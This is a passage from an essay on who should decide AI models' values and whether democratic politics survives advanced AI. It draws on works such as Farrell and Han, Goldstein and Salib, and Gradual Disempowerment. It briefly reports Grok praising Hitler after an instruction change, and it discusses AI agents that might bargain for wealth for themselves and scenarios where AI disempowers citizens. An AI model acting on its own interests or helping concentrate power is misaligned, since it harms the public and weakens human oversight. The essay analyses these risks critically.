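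Farrell uses Hanna Pitkin's book *The Concept of Representation* to explain why engineers like mini-publics. In one old theory, a good assembly is like a map, which reproduces the country's features on a smaller scale. Engineers routinely make useful simplifications of complicated things, so improving the map looks like a problem they know how to solve. But a map only provides information. Citizens haven't authorized the members of a mini-public to act for them and can't vote them out. The members have usually gone home by the time other citizens hear what they recommended.

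Whoever convened the group can ignore its recommendations. In 2019 and 2020, 150 randomly chosen French citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate change. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter," but he rejected three at once, and his government weakened or dropped many more. The members later gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their work.

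OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments in democratic decision-making had a similar weakness. The company asked for ways to let the public discuss questions such as how a model should present disputed views, and said the results would not be binding for now. Farrell points out that it did not ask who should decide when to release a new model or who should get the money. People are most likely to fight over these questions about social structure and distribution.

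As an alternative, Farrell and Han take up the philosopher John Dewey's idea of a public, which forms when people affected by the same problem recognize it and organize to deal with it. Its members are open about having interests. They work out what they want and what they can give up by meeting and bargaining repeatedly.

The main example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota organization that brings together churches, a coalition of 46 Islamic centers and other mostly East African Muslim groups, 500 childcare centers, white working-class people in rural areas, Black barbershops and students. In 2022 it was preparing a campaign for a stronger social safety net when the US Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion. Many of its progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition, barbershop members and some rural members supported the ruling. An AI that looked for the average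 opinion on abortion would have been little help.

The coalition survived because its members had practice handling conflict. Its organizers met for four hours every other Monday, and leaders from each group met for three hours a month to negotiate over strategy and power. After difficult discussions, they decided where each group could pursue its own interests and agreed to stay together without anyone having to change their mind about abortion. In 2023 they helped pass a large package of social legislation, although its supporters had only a one-seat majority in the state senate.

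This is strong evidence against the idea that politics works only when people reach agreement. It also suggests a danger in using AI to replace the slow work of organizing. A campaign can use AI to send each voter a different message, which may win an election cheaply but leaves voters with no connection to one another. Farrell and Han think AI might also strengthen publics, for instance if the Habermas Machine helped factions inside an organization compromise.

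Farrell and Han admit that they exaggerate the contrast between their approach and the one they criticize, that ISAIAH is unusual, and that strong civic associations helped the Nazis rise in Weimar Germany. But they underrate one advantage of mini-publics. Ten former bakers in a small town may have no union, no money and little spare time, but a lottery gives each of them the same chance of a seat as a lobbyist.

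### Urgency and science fiction

Farrell and Han explain how well-meaning technologists might avoid politics, but other critics see an attempt to gain power. In the December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities in Ireland, argues that warnings about superintelligence serve the people who give them. If the technology is inevitable and could destroy humanity, the public seems to need responsible experts to build it first, and democratic debate begins to look like a dangerous delay. O'Sullivan calls the result "feudal" because a small corporate elite makes the decisions and citizens are told they couldn't understand them.

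He cites the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candor. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the board left. The episode is good evidence that investors and staff could override the company's formal safeguards. It doesn't show that the warnings about AI were insincere, and a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it.

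O'Sullivan also underestimates the risk from superintelligence when he treats it mainly as a distraction from present harms such as workplace surveillance, but his political argument doesn't depend on whether it arrives. He says citizens don't need to understand how engineers train a neural network to debate whether the police should use software to predict crime, just as they don't need to understand engines to debate transport policy. He wants citizens' assemblies with real authority over such uses of software, worker participation in decisions about management software, and public or cooperative ownership of some computing power.

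In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) look for the elite's political ideal in the novels it admires. Iain M. Banks's Culture series is Musk's model for a world without money, and Bezos, Zuckerberg, Hassabis and Amodei have also praised it. In the series, vastly intelligent machines called Minds run the Culture, a society where nobody needs to work. Banks wrote that the humans' status was "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites." The Culture also has a secret service, Special Circumstances, which manipulates less enlightened civilizations for what the Minds consider their own good.

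Boucher and McAvan think technology leaders find two convenient ideas in these books: that benevolent machines can replace politics, and that a good enough future excuses ruthless methods to reach it. Machines would govern in such a future, but their inventors would have chosen the machines' values, so giving power to an AI wouldn't remove the power of the people who trained it.

But the evidence for the leaders' motives is thin. People can enjoy a novel without wanting to live under its government, so a company's actions are better evidence than its founders' reading. Boucher and McAvan don't claim that the books determined anyone's plans. Amodei did write that "the Culture's values are a winning strategy," but in a passage arguing that decent moral instincts lead toward democracy and the rule of law. Hassabis has called the series the best picture of a world after AGI, but says its political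 questions remain open.

### Who decides now

Employees of AI companies write the documents that set the models' values. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that describes how it should behave and why. A small group led by the philosopher Amanda Askell wrote it and asked outside experts for comments. OpenAI's staff write the equivalent for its models, the Model Spec. Both companies want their models to be even-handed about contested political questions, so they aren't simply training them to repeat the staff's opinions. But somebody has to decide which questions count as contested. Most developers would say that abortion is contested and evolution isn't, although many Americans reject evolution.

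A company can change these values overnight. In July 2025, Musk's company xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler." The company apologized and changed the instructions again. Voters and regulators had no part in either change, though the public outcry clearly influenced the second.

Such choices may also affect what users believe. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was a good use of persuasion, but a company that trained its model to argue for lower taxes might also have some success. That influence wouldn't let the company settle the question itself, just as newspaper owners have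 influenced voters for centuries without replacing elections.

Companies also decide who can use their models and for what purposes. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the order the following month. As the critics would predict, a private company tried to limit what an elected government could do with its technology. But the limits protected citizens from their government, and imposing them hurt the company.

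Computing power is highly concentrated. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80 percent of the capacity of the AI supercomputers they could identify, up from 40 percent in 2019, and that about three quarters of the capacity was in the United States. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Starting a serious competitor to the leading laboratories requires billions of dollars and the cooperation of several of these companies.

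Some developers, such as DeepSeek in China, let anyone download and alter their models, so a university or a political party can train its own version with different values. People then depend less on the opinions of a few companies, though the models they can alter are usually not the most capable ones. Sharing models this way does not change who owns the computers or who receives the profits.

These facts are much stronger evidence that the experts are few than that their values settle political questions. The experts have great power over their own products and growing influence over public debate, but legislatures and courts still control tax rates, welfare payments and abortion laws.

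### What governments can do

Governments sometimes overrule AI companies. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about a month while it improved its privacy notices and controls. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans certain uses of AI, such as scoring people's social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and allows fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. American export controls have stopped Nvidia from selling many of its best chips to China.

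China goes much further and requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values." The American government has also tried to influence what models say. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that told federal agencies to buy only models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. Farrell describes that order as an attempt to turn language models into political choke points. Officials would have to judge neutrality, and a company that wanted government contracts would have a reason to guess what those officials liked.

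Government power over the companies is therefore only a partial answer to the critics. A government that can ban, fine or exclude a company removes much of the worry that engineers' values will prevail because nobody can challenge them. But if it dictates the models' values, it adds to the worry that a few people will control what everyone else hears from AI.

Governments also depend on the companies for knowledge. Regulators can hardly judge a risk they learn about from the developer's own report, and the White House accord of 2026 relies on voluntary commitments. Legislators who can't evaluate a model may leave decisions about it to the developer, even though they have the legal power to decide. Weyl and Tang's proposal for more public investment in technology is partly a response to this weakness, since a state with its own engineers and computers has less need to rely on what companies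 tell it.

### Asking the public

Some companies have tried to give outsiders a say in how models behave. The most thorough experiment was Collective Constitutional AI, published in October 2023. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for an AI and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, trained a small model on it, and compared that model with one trained on the company's own rules.

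The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The models trained on them were about equally good at language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias on a standard test. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added only one principle from the experiment, which encouraged respect for disability rights.

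The participants divided into two groups, and Anthropic kept only the statements that both supported. It therefore left two proposals out of the constitution, one telling the AI to put the common good before individual preferences and the other telling it to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Anthropic found real agreement about good behavior by setting aside the disagreement that has divided socialists from liberals for two centuries.

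OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop the democratic processes it had asked for in 2023. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers and had compared their judgements with its Model Spec. The company changed some of its rules as a result and turned down other suggestions. The public therefore had some real influence, but OpenAI chose the questions and alone decided which suggestions to accept.

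In 2019 Google tried to give a permanent board a role in scrutinizing its AI, but abandoned it within days. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had spent about two years arranging for outside scrutiny of the company's AI. He says the board had nine independent members and no power to block anything. Critics objected to the inclusion of Kay Coles James, the conservative president of the Heritage Foundation, because of her remarks about gay and transgender people, and other members resigned. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* quotes at length the interview in which Suleyman gives this account. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, concluded that a company that wants its decisions to represent the public has to give power to people whose values its staff dislike.

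### Whose democracy?

The blogger Andy Masley doubts that models should represent the public at all. He distinguishes pluralist democracy, which lets people with very different beliefs govern themselves together without forcing one way of life on everyone, from homogenizing democracy, which tries to find the majority's values and impose them. Suppose a town is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim, and the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If every building needs a majority vote, they may never be allowed to build it. The vote would be democratic in a loose sense, but it would destroy a freedom that liberal democracies exist to protect.

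Masley thinks people make the same mistake about AI when they say nobody asked for it. If a quarter of the population likes chatbots, half dislikes them and the rest don't care, it doesn't follow that the majority may ban them. He also warns progressives that a model with the average voter's values would be much more conservative than the ones they use now. More Americans have a favorable opinion of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, than an unfavorable one, though some may be confusing him with Thomas Jefferson. Masley would prefer different communities to have their own powerful models.

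This is a good answer to people who want every chatbot to express the will of the majority. It also suits a world of reasonable pluralism better than a single set of publicly approved values would. But it works only for choices that people can make separately. A Catholic and an atheist can use different chatbots, but they can't live under different rules about whether a company may release a model that helps people make biological weapons. They also can't each choose who owns the data centers. Masley accepts this. He thinks AI could concentrate wealth and power in the laboratories and leave the powerful with less reason to respect voters, and he wants the public to debate what to do about it.

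His warning also applies to the critics of the technical elite, who have ideologies of their own. Weyl says openly that nobody will be confused about which of his three camps he belongs to. O'Sullivan wants workers and communities to control more of the technology, and Boucher and McAvan write from a Marxist tradition that opposes capitalism in general. These are all connected beliefs about who should own things and who should decide. The critics also disagree with one another. Habermas wanted to revive public deliberation, while Farrell and Han think enthusiasts for deliberation ignore the struggle for power.

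Having an ideology doesn't refute the critics, because they mostly object to values that are shielded from public debate, and they state their own values openly. Weyl's name for his camp, Digital Democracy, does give it a considerable advantage in a debate with technocrats and libertarians, even though a voter who would rather elect a parliament every few years and buy AI from a private company than join a data cooperative is also a democrat.

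## What would democratic politics still be needed for?

Critics of the technical elite want the public to keep control of political questions, but they also need to explain what politics does that a very good technical system could not. The British political theorist Bernard Crick offered an explanation in *In Defence of Politics* (1962). He defined politics as conciliating the different interests in a community by giving each a share in power "in proportion to their importance" to the community's welfare and survival.

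### Politics as conciliation

Crick objected to the doctrine that all human problems have technical solutions. Quill recounts in *The conflict between politics and technology is disorienting* (2015) that Crick complained that the engineer had replaced the warrior and the gentleman as the model citizen. Engineers can work out how to build a bridge, but people who want it in different places, or would rather have a hospital, need politics to decide whether to build it and where. Gamble explains in *Book review forum marking the 60th anniversary* (2023) that, for Crick, nobody can work out the public interest without first finding out what people want, and people can never all have what they want at once.

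Crick also denied that a free society has to agree on fundamentals before it can govern itself. In his first chapter, which michaelgheller reposted in *Bernard Crick wrote*, he argues that different groups hold together because they all want to survive and because they practice politics. If Republicans and Democrats agreed on how to share AI's gains, as Amodei expects, Crick would probably have called that a success of politics and no reason to stop practicing it.

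Democratic politics would still be needed under a good ruler, because anyone with the slightest flaw needs other people who are strong enough to make him listen. Aristotle conceded that a perfectly just man ought to be king, but such a man is very unlikely to appear. The same reasoning applies to an AI that people believe to be perfectly aligned.

Gamble finds Crick's book provocative but thin, with few historical examples and little about hard cases. Crick was also defending political rule rather than democracy. He distrusted referendums and unchecked majorities, and he pointed out that Britain had political rule and liberty in 1913 without being a democracy. Anyone who wants to defend elections in a world with advanced AI needs arguments beyond Crick's.

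### Five arguments for democracy

*Liberalism Forever*, published by Goldstein and Salib in August 2026, is the fullest recent defense of democratic politics. They examine whether the conditions behind five standard arguments for democracy would survive advanced AI.

The first argument is that large groups make well-informed decisions. Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority can be far more reliable than its members if each voter is more likely than not to pick the better of two options and the voters make their mistakes independently. If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. Goldstein and Salib concede that AI weakens this argument, because combining many rough guesses adds little once a single forecast is very accurate. AI could also make the guesses less independent. If all 1,001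 voters follow the advice of the same chatbot, their majority is no more reliable than the chatbot.

Democracy also gives leaders a reason to provide public goods, which many people can use at once. A dictator with $1 billion to spend who depends on 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $1 million. An elected leader who needs five million votes could give each supporter only $200, and would probably win more votes by spending the money on flood defenses or medical research. This incentive lasts as long as leaders need support from much of the population. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why AI would change that, and they are right if elections still decide who governs.

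Their third argument comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who explain democracy as a way of making promises credible. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich may promise to share their wealth, but the poor know that the rich could break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because it lets them keep setting taxes after the unrest ends, and taking the vote away would require broad consent or a coup.

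This works only if the rich have something to fear. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI surveillance might make revolution impossible, but say that new technology might also put powerful weapons within ordinary people's reach, and that AI agents might make demands of their own. However, a government that fears homemade bioweapons seems at least as likely to build a police state as a welfare state, and AI agents that bargained for a share of the wealth would want it for themselves.

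The case for democracy as a way of correcting mistakes is stronger. Voters can do this without knowing which policy is best, as long as they notice that things are going badly and can remove the people in charge. A voter might struggle to understand a law drafted by an AI, but she would notice if her payments stopped. Goldstein and Salib think AI makes this way of correcting mistakes more valuable, because nobody has experience of governing a world with advanced AI, and a dictator with a greatly extended life could keep a bad policy in place for much longer.

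Finally, democracy helps people with lasting moral disagreements live under the same laws. Rawls called this condition reasonable pluralism. Elections give different groups a voice, legislatures let them bargain, and rights protect the losers. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make compromise more important, since AIs and people with enhanced minds may want a wider range of things than people do now. They would let an AI that had reflected on morality for the equivalent of millions of years propose policies and defend them in public, though they suspect it might have trouble persuading anyone. They would give it no special power to impose those policies.

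Together, these arguments make a good case that people would need democracy at least as much as they do today. They are less convincing about whether people could keep it, because an institution can be very useful to most people and still collapse if a few powerful people would do better without it.

### Voters that anyone can copy

Goldstein and Salib accept that AI voters could break democracy. If AIs could vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could win the election by making copies of an AI that shared their opinions. This is much harder to do with human voters, because raising one takes about 18 years and parents have little control over how their children will vote. Copying is much less of a problem in markets, because an extra AI worker adds to economic output without outvoting anybody.

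They suggest several rules, many of which would have to be in the constitution so that an ordinary majority couldn't change them. An AI that only carries out one person's wishes would get no vote, because that person already has one. AIs with goals of their own might share a fixed fraction of the total vote, or the law might limit how many copies anyone could make. Another rule would require each new copy to receive randomly varied political opinions.

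A cap on AIs' share of the vote would have to be low. If AIs held 10 percent of the vote and all supported the same candidate, the other candidate would need almost 56 percent of the human vote to win, a share no American presidential candidate has reached since Ronald Reagan in 1984. Giving AIs random opinions raises a different problem, because somebody has to choose the range. If the rules made 60 percent of new AIs favor higher taxes, whoever picked that figure would decide how the AIs voted on taxes.

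### Rulers who don't need their citizens

Crick's definition has a weakness that doesn't depend on copying. If interests get a share in power in proportion to their importance to the community, people who stop being important may lose their share. Crick himself thought rulers usually compromise out of prudence, because ruling alone would take more violence and risk than they are willing to accept.

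*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this reason for prudence. States have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, which has given rulers a reason to educate their subjects and extend political rights. If AI produces most of the wealth, a government can collect most of its taxes from AI profits and loses little by neglecting its citizens. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore public opinion.

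Even dictators need people to staff the police and the army, and those people sometimes refuse orders that robots might carry out. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

This could happen without anyone planning it. Companies automate because their competitors do, and governments automate their offices because it is cheaper and often better for the public. People might become much richer, and elections might continue. But politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones, and protests would have little effect on a state that didn't need its citizens' cooperation. Redistribution could make the problem worse, because people who once financed the state would depend on it for their income.

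In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a similar future, which he considers unlikely but catastrophic. A feudal lord was far richer than his peasants, but he still needed a steward, a butcher and a blacksmith. A family that owns a car factory today needs workers and customers, and it pays taxes when it employs people, makes a profit and buys things. With good enough robots, the family could convert the factory to make more robots, which would grow its food and build its houses. It would need neither workers nor customers, and there would be no wages or sales to tax. The family would have no material reason to support a basic income.

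Carvalho also cites evidence that AI can already help governments contain protest. Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that these purchases quell it.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, ideology could lose its influence without anyone resolving an ideological dispute. The ten former bakers might still believe that the owner owes them a share of the profits, and the owner might still disagree. But the bakers could no longer threaten to stop work, and a government that didn't need them would have little reason to take their side. They would have lost the means to pursue the argument, and someone who saw fewer strikes and calmer elections might wrongly conclude that it had been settled.

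People might even discuss politics more than they do now. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future of human culture to the present situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence within the states around them. Socialism and conservatism could likewise survive as subjects of lively debate with little influence on government.

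Their proposed remedies include tracking how many major business decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to pay for redistribution and for human participation in important industries. They also suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. They admit that limits on AI would mostly buy time, since countries that gave up growth could fall behind those that didn't. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

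Carvalho wants competition authorities to worry less about consumer prices and more about how much of the economy one person controls. In his example, an investor buys 51 percent of a company, uses it to buy 51 percent of ten others, and uses those to buy 51 percent of a hundred more. The investor then controls all 111 companies but is entitled to only about 30 percent of their combined profits.

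He also wants to choose some legislators by lot. Unlike the members of a typical citizens' assembly, they would have real votes. He expects AI to make governments better at delivering what everyone wants, but worse at balancing what different people want. It would then matter more for legislators to share ordinary citizens' interests than to have expertise.

### The comparison with the industrial revolution

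Goldstein and Salib think such pessimism repeats Karl Marx's mistake. Marx correctly saw that industrialization was pushing down wages and concentrating wealth, and predicted that capitalism would end in a crisis. Instead, wages rose enormously and political power spread. Markets created jobs nobody in his time could have imagined, such as ultrasound technician, and democracies built welfare states. Goldstein and Salib expect that if AI puts most people out of work, most people will vote for redistribution.

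The history supports them less than they suggest. When Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, most British men and all British women still couldn't vote for Parliament. Nearly all men got the vote only in 1918, after millions had fought in the First World War. Carvalho argues that European elites gave up wealth and power because they feared riots, strikes and revolution. The industrial revolution made workers more necessary by gathering them in factories that couldn't run without them, whereas advanced AI would make them less necessary.

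But people in today's democracies already have the vote, which Victorian workers had to win, and this difference also favors Goldstein and Salib. Pensioners show how much the vote can matter. Most of them neither work nor fight, yet politicians are very reluctant to cut their pensions. This is a serious problem for the view that only people whom rulers need can have power, although pensioners also benefit from living among workers who expect to retire.

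Being needed has never been enough by itself to secure political rights. American slaveholders depended on the labor of the people they enslaved. Southern states later took the vote away from most Black men while still relying on their work. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900, even though the Constitution had prohibited racial discrimination in voting since 1870. People who have the vote can therefore lose it quickly if those who want to take it away control the government.

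Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with oil states. The Gulf states own their oil and need only a few citizens to extract and sell it. If private citizens owned the AI, the government would depend on them for taxes, and they could refuse to pay. Even if a single company owned all the AI, voters could elect a government to seize the company and share out its wealth. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil, which suggests that an established democracy can survive a windfall. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. And a government that seized the only AI company would own the source of the country's wealth, just as the Gulf states do.

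They also doubt that human work would lose its value. Even if AI did everything better, its time might be so valuable on some tasks that employers would still pay people well to do the rest, just as a surgeon who types quickly may still employ a typist. They acknowledge that this reasoning fails if AI competes with people for resources they need to live, such as land and energy.

Another weak point of *Gradual Disempowerment* is its assumption that AI progress continues without interruption, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes in scenarios of this kind. Voters who were losing their jobs could elect a government that interrupted that progress, if they acted while elections still gave them control.

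### Owning AI or having access to it

There are two main ways to keep ordinary people powerful. One is to spread the ownership of AI and the income from it, and the other is to spread the use of AI itself. They would change different things:

| | Shared ownership | Wider access |
|---|---|---|
| What each person gets | Shares in AI companies, or payments from them | A capable AI adviser, or a model to run and alter |
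| Effect on income | Direct, and it reaches people who can't work | Indirect, and largest for people with money to invest |
| Effect on the AI companies | Citizens can outvote other owners if they hold enough voting shares | Customers can switch, so each company has less power |
| Main danger | Whoever manages the shares controls everyone's income | Criminals and private armies get powerful AI too |

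Goldstein and Salib argue that redistribution would itself spread ownership, so the state would depend on taxes from many citizens instead of a few. As Imas pointed out, a former baker with shares in her own name would also be less dependent on the government.

Owning shares in companies wouldn't necessarily give citizens any control over them. Under Altman's 2021 plan, citizens would together own about 22 percent of each company after ten years, and the other shareholders could still outvote them. The 22 percent figure also assumes that no citizens sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up controlling much of Russian industry.

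Wider access would give the baker an AI adviser as good as the owner's. It could help her deal with the government, like the agents Hall proposes, and organize with other former workers. Goldstein and Salib note that MacAskill has proposed distributing such advisers to strengthen citizens against their governments. Barak similarly wants to prevent a monopoly on intelligence, and *Plurality* describes related participatory technology.

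The adviser could also help her plan a new bakery, but she would still need money for ovens and robots. This is why Carvalho thinks cheap, widely available AI would solve only part of the problem. It would weaken the leading AI companies and make it easier for other countries to have their own AI. But it wouldn't make employers need human workers again, and people who already had capital and connections would benefit most.

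Spreading AI too widely could also leave governments unable to govern. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe free societies as keeping to a narrow path between a state nobody can resist and one that can't keep order. AI could push them off either side by giving the state vast surveillance powers or by making private groups so capable that the state loses its legitimacy. Wider access reduces the first danger but increases the second. If anyone could use AI to design a virus, the government would have to restrict some uses, and officials would again decide who got what.

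A country might reasonably want both shared ownership, which would do more for people's incomes, and wider access, which would do more to help them argue and organize. Neither would replace the check that soldiers provide when they refuse to fire on a crowd. A democracy with robot police would need a way to make the robots refuse unlawful orders, and somebody outside the government would have to decide which orders were unlawful.
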